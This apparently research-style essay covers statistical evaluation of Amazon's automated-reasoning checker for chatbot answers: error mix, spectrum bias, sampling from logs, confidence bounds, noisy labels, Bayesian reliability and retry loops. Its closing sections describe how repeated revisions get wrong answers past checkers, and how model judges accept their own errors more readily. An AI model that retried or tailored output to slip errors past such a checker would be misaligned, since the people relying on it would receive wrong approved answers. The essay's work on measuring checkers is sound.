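Suppose a checker accepts 1% of the answers that state the opposite of the policy and 9% of those that overlook an exception. The test set consists mostly of the first kind, but the chatbot in use mostly makes the second kind of mistake.

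| Kind of wrong answer | Share accepted | Number in the test | Accepted in the test | Number in use | Accepted in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the opposite of the policy | 1% | 900 | 9 | 200 | 2 |
| Overlooks an exception | 9% | 100 | 9 | 800 | 72 |
| All wrong answers | – | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) |

False acceptances rise fourfold, although the checker and the number of wrong answers stay the same. If a third of all answers are wrong and recall stays at 14.9%, measured soundness falls from 99.4% to 97.6% and precision from 94% to 80%.

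If the tester had published the rate for each kind of error, a buyer could have calculated the 7.4% in advance from the chatbot's mix of errors. Bayless and colleagues publish how many items of each kind were in the test, but they don't break down the ten false acceptances by kind. Outsiders can't do so either, because the test set isn't public. Even with a breakdown, a buyer would have no rate for any kind of error that the test leaves out.

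Learned checkers detect some kinds of error much more reliably than others. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of false statements in scientific text, measured how well models could locate the altered words. GPT-4o's accuracy was 66% for negations but only 47% for replaced names or terms, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 69% and 13%. These results may not carry over to Amazon's checker, which uses a solver and has to reject wrong answers rather than locate the errors in them. But 60% of the wrong answers in Amazon's test are reversals, so the 1.8% could be too low for a chatbot that seldom contradicts the policy outright.

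### Operational profiles and spectrum bias

Software engineers had this problem long before language models. A program may fail often at one task and never at another, so its failure rate depends on what people use it for. Engineers therefore write an operational profile, a complete list of the program's tasks with the probability of each, and test the tasks in those proportions. John Musa helped develop the method in the 1980s. Slides by Musa (1999) give the example of Fone Follower, a call-forwarding system. Answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager make up 18% of its use, unanswered ones 17% and fax calls 15%.

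Suppose Fone Follower failed on 1% of fax calls and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.15% for users who matched Musa's profile, but 0.6% for an office where 60% of the calls were faxes.

A checker needs a more complicated profile because its input depends on both the questions customers ask and the mistakes the chatbot makes in answering them. Even if customers keep asking the same questions, the profile changes when the company replaces the chatbot's model.

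Medical researchers have met the same problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why many diagnostic tests had proved worthless after early promise. One reason was that the studies had included too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is. Doctors now call this spectrum bias.

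Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how the effect arises. Most diseases range from mild to severe, and a test is most likely to be wrong about people near the dividing line. Their example is a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either definitely pregnant or accompanying someone who is, so the test would appear to perform better than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

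They also describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In the first study, researchers try it on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 uninfected patients from an orthopedic clinic. It detects 97% of the infections and clears 97% of the uninfected patients. A positive result in that group would be right about 96% of the time. A family doctor knows that only about 10% of patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, and corrects for this with the same formula as for a checker's precision, which gives 78%. In a second study, of a general population where 10% are infected, the test detects only 72% of infections and clears 92% of the uninfected, so a positive result is right only half the time.

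So the doctor's correction for the share of infected patients accounts for less than half of the fall from 96% to 50%. The rest comes from the harder cases in the general population. A buyer who takes Amazon's 1.8% and 14.9% and adjusts only for how often their own chatbot is wrong could run into the same problem. An answer that misses an obscure exception to the policy is harder to detect than one that reverses the policy, just as an early infection is harder to detect than an advanced one.

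A test's error rates can also change with the share of people who are sick. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between how common a disease was and how well the test performed. There is now direct evidence of such a link for the checkers of language models.

### Learned checkers outside their original data

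Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Errors by stronger models were harder to catch in all three subjects and for nearly every checker. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

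A better chatbot can therefore lead to more wrong approvals. If a company replaces the weak model with the strong one and keeps the same checker, f rises from 32% to 83%, so wrong approvals increase unless the new model makes less than about 39% as many mistakes as the old one. These rates come from problems that every model got wrong at least once, so they might differ on a more ordinary mix of problems.

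Recall also changed, but because of problem difficulty. The checkers accepted fewer correct solutions to hard problems, partly because they worked out their own answers for comparison and got them wrong. Difficulty had no consistent effect on false acceptances. A test of easy questions would therefore overstate recall, even if its false-acceptance rate were accurate.

The examples used to train a checker can also become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models. On competition-style mathematics problems, every judge did worse with pairs from newer, stronger models than with pairs like those it had trained on. Judges trained on the newer answers beat the old judges on them by up to 7.6 percentage points, and all but one of these new judges did worse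 on the older models' answers than on the newer ones', so greater difficulty in judging the newer answers can't be the whole explanation for the drop. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in training.

The largest drop comes from mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score solutions step by step, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first mistake in ProcessBench, an older test. It scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of 200 solutions by leading models of 2025. Weak checkers did badly on Hard2Verify because they marked nearly every step as correct. The published scores for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 86% of the wrong steps. The two tests differ in several ways, including the difficulty of the problems, the strength of the models that solved them and the grading. Hard2Verify counts any step that relies on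 an earlier mistake as wrong. The older score was a poor guide to performance on the newer task, but the drop doesn't show which of these differences mattered most.

A change of subject can have a similar effect. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. In a separate comparison of five models, false-acceptance rates were 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

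All six models in the study were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. If a company uses the same model as chatbot and judge, but tests the judge on answers written by other models, it will underestimate how often the judge accepts the chatbot's wrong answers.

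Researchers disagree about how well results on artificial errors carry over to natural ones. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide hallucination tests into three kinds. Natural tests collect models' ordinary mistakes, semi-natural tests provoke mistakes (for instance by withholding a document that the model needs), and synthetic tests insert mistakes. They warn that a score on synthetic errors may partly reflect how the testers made the errors. By this classification, ConditionalQA-logic is mostly synthetic. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text and Its Application* (2026) supports the warning with measurements showing that language models did substantially worse at finding errors that had led to published corrections than at finding single words that the researchers had replaced.

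*HalluPeer* is a counterexample, because it trained a detector only on inserted errors and the training carried over to natural ones. The detector found all 20 genuine hallucinations in the 1,161 real peer reviews. But it also wrongly flagged 22.1% of the reviews without one, or about 250 reviews.

None of these studies tested Amazon's checker. Persuasive reasoning can mislead a judge but not the checker's solver. However, the checker's language models may translate a chatbot's long or unusual answers less accurately than an annotator's short ones. How much the 1.8% would change won't be known until someone runs the test on natural errors.

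### Building a test set from logged use

A company that already runs a chatbot can test the checker on logged requests. The simplest method is to draw a random sample or take every request from a chosen period. Answers that the chatbot rewrote after a rejection belong in a separate sample, because rewriting changes which errors are left.

*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a UCSF chapter for medical students, warns against recruiting sick and healthy people separately. Such a sample can't show how common the disease is, and it tends to contain unusually clear-cut cases. A test set made of known blunders from customer complaints, with some good answers added for balance, has both faults, and it also leaves out every mistake that no customer noticed.

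People then have to label each answer as right or wrong without seeing the checker's verdict. Otherwise the study can have the second problem that Ransohoff and Feinstein identified in medical research, where a test looks better than it is because its result influenced the diagnosis it is compared with. A reviewer who sees "valid" and a list of supporting rules may well agree without rereading the policy. Reviewers should also work from the policy's original English, since the formal rules may contain the mistake that the test is meant to find.

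Labeling the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours each, though a question about a refund should take much less. A company can reduce the work by first deciding which rates it needs. Measured soundness and precision require labels only for the answers that the checker accepted, because the log already contains the total number of requests. The false-acceptance rate and recall also require labels for some of the rejected answers.

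Suppose a log contains 10,000 requests, and the checker accepted the answers to 1,060 of them and rejected the other 8,940. Reviewers label one in five of the accepted answers and one in sixty of the rejected ones. To estimate totals for the whole log, the company multiplies the counts from the accepted sample by 5 and those from the rejected sample by 60.

| | Labeled | Right | Wrong | Estimated right in the log | Estimated wrong in the log |
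|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 212 | 200 | 12 | 1,000 | 60 |
| Rejected | 149 | 95 | 54 | 5,700 | 3,240 |
| Total | 361 | 295 | 66 | 6,700 | 3,300 |

Measured soundness is an estimated 99.4% and precision an estimated 94.3%. The company could have calculated both from the first row alone. With the second row, it can also estimate that a third of the chatbot's answers are wrong, that the checker accepts 1.8% of the wrong ones, and that recall is 14.9%.

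Without the multiplication, the 361 labels would give a false-acceptance rate of 18% (12 of 66), which is ten times too high, and a recall of 68% (200 of 295). This kind of mistake is called partial verification bias, and it arises when the test's result affects who gets the definitive examination. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman's *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* includes it among five common biases in medical studies.

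Reviewers should also record what kind of error each wrong answer contains, so that the company can recalculate f if the mix of errors changes. A random sample may contain few or no examples of a rare but costly error, such as promising a loan at the wrong interest rate. Altered answers are useful for testing such errors, provided the company reports their results separately from the overall rate. If engineers use some of the labeled cases to improve the rules or the checker, they need other cases to measure the result.

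The sample becomes outdated when the company changes the chatbot's model or its policy, or when customers start asking about something new. A company that hasn't launched its chatbot has no log, but it can give the chatbot questions that customers once asked its staff and label the answers. The resulting sample contains real questions and the chatbot's own mistakes, although people may ask a chatbot different things than they would ask a person.

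## Working out how much the number of tests can show

Bayless and colleagues report 100% soundness for one version of their checker. The figure comes from the smaller test on Ryanair's refund policy, in which the checker accepted none of 18 wrong answers after people had corrected its formal rules. But a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten would also accept none of the 18 about 15% of the time, so a test of this size isn't enough to reliably distinguish it from a perfect one.

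The test has 62 items from three sources: statements copied from the policy, questions and answers that a language model generated, and questions and answers that three people wrote. The researchers labeled the items by hand and kept about a third of them out of the correction process. If that third had the same share of wrong answers as the whole test, only about six of the 18 wrong answers were not used to correct the rules.

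Before the corrections, the checker had accepted 2 of the same 18. This difference is weak evidence that the corrections made it safer. If they had made no difference, each of the two cases where the versions disagreed would have been equally likely to favor either version, and both would have favored the corrected one a quarter of the time.

### What a clean result rules out

Let f be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If the tests are independent, the chance that it rejects n wrong answers in a row is (1 − f)^n. A clean result is unlikely when f is high, so it counts against high values of f. Statisticians usually rule out any value that would have produced such a result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives

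f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 18 tests this is 15.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If many testers calculated limits this way, at most 5% of the limits would fall below the true rate. The 95% doesn't mean that this checker's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 15.3%.

The same calculation works for the other rates, each with its own denominator.

| Result after the corrections | Count | Limit at 95% confidence |
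|---|---|---|
| Measured soundness of 100% | 0 of 62 decisions | At least 95.3% |
| Precision of 100% | 0 of 20 acceptances | At least 86.1% |
| False-acceptance rate of 0% | 0 of 18 wrong answers | At most 15.3% |

The uncorrected version scored 96.8% for soundness, which is above the lower limit for the corrected version. If we count only the six or so new wrong answers, the upper limit on the false-acceptance rate rises to 39%.

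For larger tests, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small f, the logarithm of 1 − f is close to −f. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the underlying bound, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, to safety tests of AI models. If a model refuses all 520 harmful prompts in one widely used set, its harm rate is at most 0.57% at 95% confidence, provided that the prompts are roughly independent.

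The formula can also be solved for the number of wrong answers a checker must reject, without accepting any, to support a given claim. A sample of real answers also contains right ones, so the total number of answers to collect is larger.

| False-acceptance rate to support | Wrong answers, all rejected | Total answers if a third are wrong | Total answers if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About 900 | About 6,000 |
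| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 9,000 | About 60,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 9 million | About 60 million |

A single false acceptance raises the first requirement from 299 to 473, and a second raises it to 628. A checker with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-answer test, which allows no mistakes. A tester should work out such chances in advance, which statisticians call power analysis. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends power analysis for choosing the number of test items. It also recommends keeping the data used for tuning separate from the data used for the final score.

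Clean results also become less informative as the rates being compared get lower. Kaur calculates that 458 clean tests are ten times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%. But 520 clean tests are only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so they hardly help distinguish those two rates.

A small test can still support a modest claim. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes an evaluation procedure that its developers tried on 20 components with nothing to find, and it wrongly admitted none of them. The developers report an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false admissions, below the 20% they had chosen beforehand as tolerable, so they counted the test as passed. They also state that the test did not show the procedure to have no false positives.

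### An interval for ten false acceptances

In Amazon's main test, the strictest setting accepted 10 of 558 wrong answers, or 1.8%. When there are failures, the same reasoning gives a limit on each side. The upper limit is the rate at which ten or fewer false acceptances would have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which ten or more would have that chance. This range, called the Clopper-Pearson or "exact" interval, is 0.9% to 3.3% here. For measured soundness, with 10 false acceptances in 1,689 decisions, it is 98.9% to 99.7%. The test therefore doesn't quite establish Amazon's target of 99%, even assuming all the decisions were independent.

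Many papers use a simpler formula: the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). For Amazon's main test it gives 0.7% to 2.9%, which is a little too low at both ends. For the Ryanair test it gives exactly 0% with no margin of error, even though 18 tests can't prove the checker perfect.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly this formula does on small tests. They simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often the formula's intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is another standard formula, or a Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval too wide, though for a safety claim too wide is better than too narrow.

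### Repeated runs of the same answer

The 558 decisions were not independent, because they came from running the checker three times on each of 186 wrong answers. If the checker accepts a wrong answer once, it will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, where the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the second and third runs add no information.

Amazon's checker wasn't quite that consistent, because ten isn't a multiple of three. But the paper doesn't report which answers the checker accepted, so the ten false acceptances could have come from ten different answers, each accepted once, or from as few as four, with three accepted every time and the fourth accepted once.

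Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against treating repeated runs of an item as separate items. One remedy is to average each item's runs and calculate the standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate is likely to be, from those averages. The estimate stays at 1.8%, but its standard error depends on how the ten acceptances were spread across the items.

| Method | Standard error |
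|---|---|
| Treating all 558 decisions as independent | 0.56 points |
| Grouping by answer, if ten answers passed once each | 0.55 points |
| Grouping by answer, if four answers account for all ten | 0.94 points |

In the last case the simple formula gives an interval that starts slightly below zero, so an exact interval is safer. For three wrong answers accepted out of 186, the upper limit is 4.6%, and for four it is 5.4%. The true false-acceptance rate could therefore be around 5%, nearly three times the measured rate. Amazon could narrow this down by publishing how many answers the checker accepted once, twice and three times.

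Repeated runs are still useful because they average out the checker's randomness. In an example by Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

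The right error bar also depends on what the tester wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the population of similar questions. Rerunning Amazon's checker thousands of times on the same 186 answers would show almost exactly how often it accepts them. But a customer wants to know how often it accepts other answers like these, and only testing more answers can reduce that uncertainty.

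Answers can also be related because they concern the same document. Amazon's questions came from 59 documents, and a mistake in one document's rules could affect every question about it. Accounting for such groups can make the standard error much larger. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 when he grouped questions by passage and 0.44 when he didn't.

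If all the answers about a document succeeded or failed together, Amazon's test would have only 59 independent trials. Even a result with no false acceptances could not then support a claimed false-acceptance rate below 5%. The effective number of independent trials is probably between 59 and 558. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* involved the same choice about what to count as a trial. Counting each component under each condition gave 0 failures in 54 and an upper limit of 5.4%, but the paper bases its claim on the 20 components and the limit of 13.9%.

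*evalci* (2026) presents a free program that does these calculations and groups results by item when it computes error bars. But Bowyer and colleagues found that grouped standard errors are also too small when a test has few groups, and they suggest a Bayesian model of the groups instead.

### Mistakes in the reference labels

All these intervals assume that the labels are right. When the rate being measured is near 1%, a labeling error of 1% can matter more than any other source of error. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and no wrong ones, and is tested on 1,000 answers labeled as wrong. If ten of them are really right, the checker will accept about nine and appear to have a false-acceptance rate of 0.9%. Collecting more answers wouldn't help, because the number of mislabeled ones would grow in proportion.

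Mistakes in the labels can also cause false acceptances to be missed. Suppose the annotators in Amazon's test overlooked an exception and labelled four wrong answers as right, about 1% of the 377 answers with that label. If the checker overlooked it too and accepted all four on each of the three runs, correcting the labels would raise the number of false acceptances from 10 to 22 and lower measured soundness from 99.4% to 98.7%. The answer key for the law school questions in Raza and Milic-Frayling's test did contain such mistakes, although correcting them improved the score.

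Measured soundness depends only on the labels of accepted answers, so a second set of reviewers would need to recheck at most 179 answers, the number accepted at the strictest setting.

Some testers instead use a language model to label the answers, then correct for its mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for language models that grade other models' answers.

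For example, a company asks a language-model judge to grade 1,000 answers that its checker approved, and the judge flags 60 as wrong. The company has also compared the judge with human reviewers on a separate set of answers. There the judge flagged 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and left 97% of the right ones alone (its specificity), so it raised false alarms on 3%. If π is the true share of wrong answers among those approved, the share that the judge flags should be

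0.80 × π + 0.03 × (1 − π).

Setting this equal to 6% and solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The share of wrong answers here is 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%, which is about 39 of the 1,000 answers. The judge flagged 31 of them, and its other 29 flags were false alarms.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the judge's error rates. If the 3% came from 3 false alarms on 100 right answers, its exact interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the corrected figure drops from 3.9% to 1.3%, and at 6% it drops to zero. By the variance formula Lee and colleagues use, the company would need human labels for over 1,700 right answers to estimate the result to within about one percentage point, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers. Without a judge, human reviewers could get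 the same precision by labeling about 1,440 of the approved answers, so for rates this low the judge may not save any work.

Recent studies have run into these limits:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find pairs of reviewers' comments that make similar points. The judge left alone 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If it flags less than 3.2% of a new set, the formula gives a negative share, which the researchers replaced with zero.
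- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels from which to estimate its judge's specificity on a set of film recommendations. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that flagged no defects at all in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. No formula can recover the defects from a count of zero flags.

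*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. The formula also assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new answers as on the ones people labeled. More test items don't remove a judge's bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows this for comparisons between AI systems, where a judge that favors one system keeps favoring it on every new item, so only additional judges can average out the bias.

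### Failure rates too low to test for

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have long worked with failure targets far below 1%. A common requirement for flight-control software is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test this. Software that just met the target would fail about once in ten billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, it would take 114 years.

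They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that a tester can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. A checker for chatbot answers is closer to this exception than to flight control, since a tester can run it on stored answers at any time and on many machines. Amazon's checker takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer. At 10 seconds each, 100 copies of it could check 3 million wrong answers in less than four days.

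Butler and Finelli also note that someone has to determine whether each output is correct, which is the main obstacle to testing a checker. If a person needed five minutes to label an answer, labeling 3 million would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. Deliberately altered answers would need no labeling, but the result would apply only to errors of that kind.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers tried to remove a fault after each failure. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By 130 failures, the running time had grown nearly twelvefold, to 74,364 units, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold,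 to 1,054.

Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long period of testing. A checker needs the same retesting when its developers change a rule or replace one of its language models, because those changes can also introduce faults.

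Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody could show that complex software met such a target, not that the target is meaningless. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is a reasonable demand, because it would still mean a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

A clean test is usually only part of the evidence. People may have reviewed the formal rules line by line, or the same checker may have worked well on similar policies. Bayesian inference can include this other evidence in a prior, which gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test. It then updates those probabilities with the test results.

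If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before testing, then after 18 tests without a failure, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 14.6%, close to the earlier limit of 15.3%. There is also only a 51% chance that the checker would reject all of the next 18 wrong answers. But hardly anyone who had reviewed the rules would consider a failure rate of 90% as likely as one of 1%. Few people could state a probability for every possible rate, though, and the result may depend on details they made up.

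Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only part of a prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, gives the example of an assessor who says only "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in a thousand. Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion, so an arbitrary choice of prior can't give the assessor unjustified confidence.

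To see how this works for a checker, suppose the assessor holds the same belief about its false-acceptance rate and wants to show that the rate is at most 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate that the belief allows. It puts the other 20% just above 1%, where the checker misses the target but is most likely to pass the tests anyway. After n clean tests, the odds that it meets the target are

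(0.80/0.20) × (0.999/0.99)^n.

The 18 clean tests on Ryanair's policy would raise the assessor's confidence only from 80% to 82.5%. Reaching 95% would take 173 clean tests. The table gives the number of clean tests needed for other beliefs and targets.

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most a tenth of the target | Target 1% | Target 0.1% | Target one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 3,270 | About 3.3 million |
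| 80% | 173 | 1,731 | About 1.7 million |
| 90% | 83 | 830 | About 0.8 million |

Strong earlier evidence reduces the number of tests needed to a third or less of what the zero-failure bound requires. A target of one in a million still requires hundreds of thousands of tests, and nearly all the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that combining different kinds of evidence raises the level of reliability engineers can demonstrate, but not enough for the most demanding targets.

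The method is also very sensitive to failures. One prior that fits the assessor's statement puts all 80% on a rate of exactly zero. A single false acceptance rules out zero, so under that prior the confidence that the checker meets the target falls from 80% to 0%. To get a useful answer after a failure, the assessor has to specify more of the prior, such as how likely the rate is to be extremely low.

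Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when tests may be related to one another, a long run without failures can lower confidence that a system is reliable enough. This eventually happens if the assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level. One way to understand this is that an unreliable system can produce a long run without failures if its successes tend to come in streaks. For example, a checker has such a run if it has rejected the same few wrong answers hundreds of times.

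More recent work focuses on use after testing. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates the worst-case probability that a program will get through a given amount of future use without failing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related scheme for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator limits the risk at first and relaxes the limits as safe driving accumulates. A company could introduce a checker in the same way by having staff read every approved answer in the first months. This would add labeled cases while limiting the harm from false acceptances.

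## Allowing for answers that are retried until they pass

When Amazon's checker rejects an answer, the chatbot can revise it and resubmit it. The 99.4% doesn't cover this use, because the test behind it didn't allow retries, and each retry gives the chatbot another chance to get a wrong answer through. Balcan and colleagues warn that a learned checker with a low average error rate is "not secure against adaptive use". Rewritten answers may also no longer resemble those used to measure the error rate.

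### The chance that a wrong answer eventually passes

Suppose a customer asks about something that the policy doesn't mention, and the chatbot makes up a new answer each time the checker rejects the last one. Every attempt is wrong, and the checker accepts each one with probability f, its false-acceptance rate. If the attempts are independent, it rejects all of the first k with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that it accepts a wrong answer within k attempts is therefore

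1 − (1 − f)^k.

At Amazon's rate of 1.8%, this is about 5% after three attempts, 17% after ten and 84% after 100.

The problem wouldn't show up in a log of individual decisions. With 1,000 such questions and up to 100 attempts at each, the checker would make about 46,500 decisions and accept about 837 wrong answers. That is 1.8% of decisions, so measured soundness would be 98.2%, but 84% of customers would have received a wrong answer that the checker had approved.

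Most questions do have a right answer, and retries help with those too, because Amazon's checker rejects 85% of right answers the first time. The overall effect depends on how the chatbot's mistakes are spread across questions. The table below uses the rates from Amazon's test to compare two imaginary chatbots that both get 67% of first attempts right. Chatbot A has a 67% chance of being right on every attempt at every question, while Chatbot B is always right on 67% of questions and always wrong on the rest. The figures are shares of all requests.

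| Attempts allowed | A: right answer approved | A: wrong answer approved | B: right answer approved | B: wrong answer approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 1.6% | 25.8% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 3.8% | 53.7% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 94.4% | 5.6% | 67.0% | 27.6% |

A single-answer test can't distinguish these chatbots. If we count each request once, allowing a second attempt takes both below Amazon's 99% target. With more attempts, chatbot A's measured soundness falls towards 94.4%, the checker's precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that this limit holds whenever all questions are equally hard. Chatbot B's measured soundness falls towards 67%, the score of a checker that accepts everything.

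Real models are somewhat uneven, like chatbot B. In data that Iyengar analyzed, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 27% of its attempts at 128 math problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

The formula also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) simulated independent mistakes on stored answers to four sets of math and programming problems, averaging 16 attempts per problem. A 1% false-acceptance rate left 15–17% of problems with a wrong accepted answer, a 2% rate left 30–31%, and a 5% rate left 62–79%. The last two ranges are somewhat higher than the formula gives for 16 attempts, because each accepted answer freed attempts for the remaining problems.

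Real checkers' mistakes tend to cluster. Bae also tested reward models, which are neural networks that score answers, with thresholds set to accept about 5% of wrong answers. These models accepted a wrong answer on 28–53% of hard problems, fewer than in most of the simulations, probably because they often accept wrong answers to some problems and rarely to others. In the extreme case, if every answer to 1.8% of the questions passed and no other wrong answer did, retries would add no false acceptances.

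Even with clustering, one reward model accepted a right answer for only 4% of a set of difficult science questions and a wrong answer for 28%. A perfect checker with the same number of attempts would have accepted right answers for 90%.

To keep the chance of a wrong approval below 1% over ten independent attempts, f must be about 0.1%. Supporting that rate takes a test in which the checker rejects every one of nearly 3,000 wrong answers. Alternatively, one can test the whole retry loop, counting each question once and including some unanswerable questions. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) develops statistical guarantees for the curve relating the correctness of a checker's choice to the number of attempts. In that setting, generating the answers costs more than labeling them.

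Logical soundness holds for any number of retries, because the false acceptance rate f is zero. A worst-case bound weakens with retries, but k attempts can raise the chance of a false acceptance at most k-fold. In Freivalds' matrix test, each round halves the bound, so ten extra rounds make up for a thousand extra attempts. A trustable verifier's per-problem guarantee also holds under retries, on the problems it covers.

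### Amazon's revision experiment

Bayless and colleagues tried a retry loop on their own test set. Whenever the checker rejected an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it using the checker's feedback, up to ten times. The share of accepted answers rose from 10.5% (55 answers) to 15.5% after one revision, 19.2% after three, 21.3% after five and 23.6% (123 answers) after ten.

They ran the same loop with four other checkers, giving each one's feedback to the same model. Fourteen of the questions had no answer in the source document, so they counted any accepted answer to those questions as a false acceptance. The last column of the table shows what the retry formula predicts for eleven checks (the original answer and ten revisions), based on each checker's false-acceptance rate in the main test.

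| Checker | Accepted at first | After 1 revision | After 10 revisions | Unanswerable questions accepted, of 14 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 3 of 3 translations agree | 10.5% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Judge panel, 3 of 3 approve | 23.8% | 68.2% | 77.6% | 9 | 6.4 |
| FACTS judge, span by span | 38.7% | 93.1% | 100% | 14 | 11.7 |
| FACTS judge, JSON output | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 14 | 12.1 |
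| Single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 14 | – |

Amazon's checker did far better than the others on the unanswerable questions. But it accepted one of only 14, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from under 1% to 34%.

The other checkers show how revising an answer differs from drawing a fresh one. After one round of feedback, the span-by-span FACTS judge accepted revised versions of about 89% of the answers it had just rejected, though it had accepted only 71% of correct answers in the main test. The feedback apparently led the model to write what this judge accepts, which may not be true.

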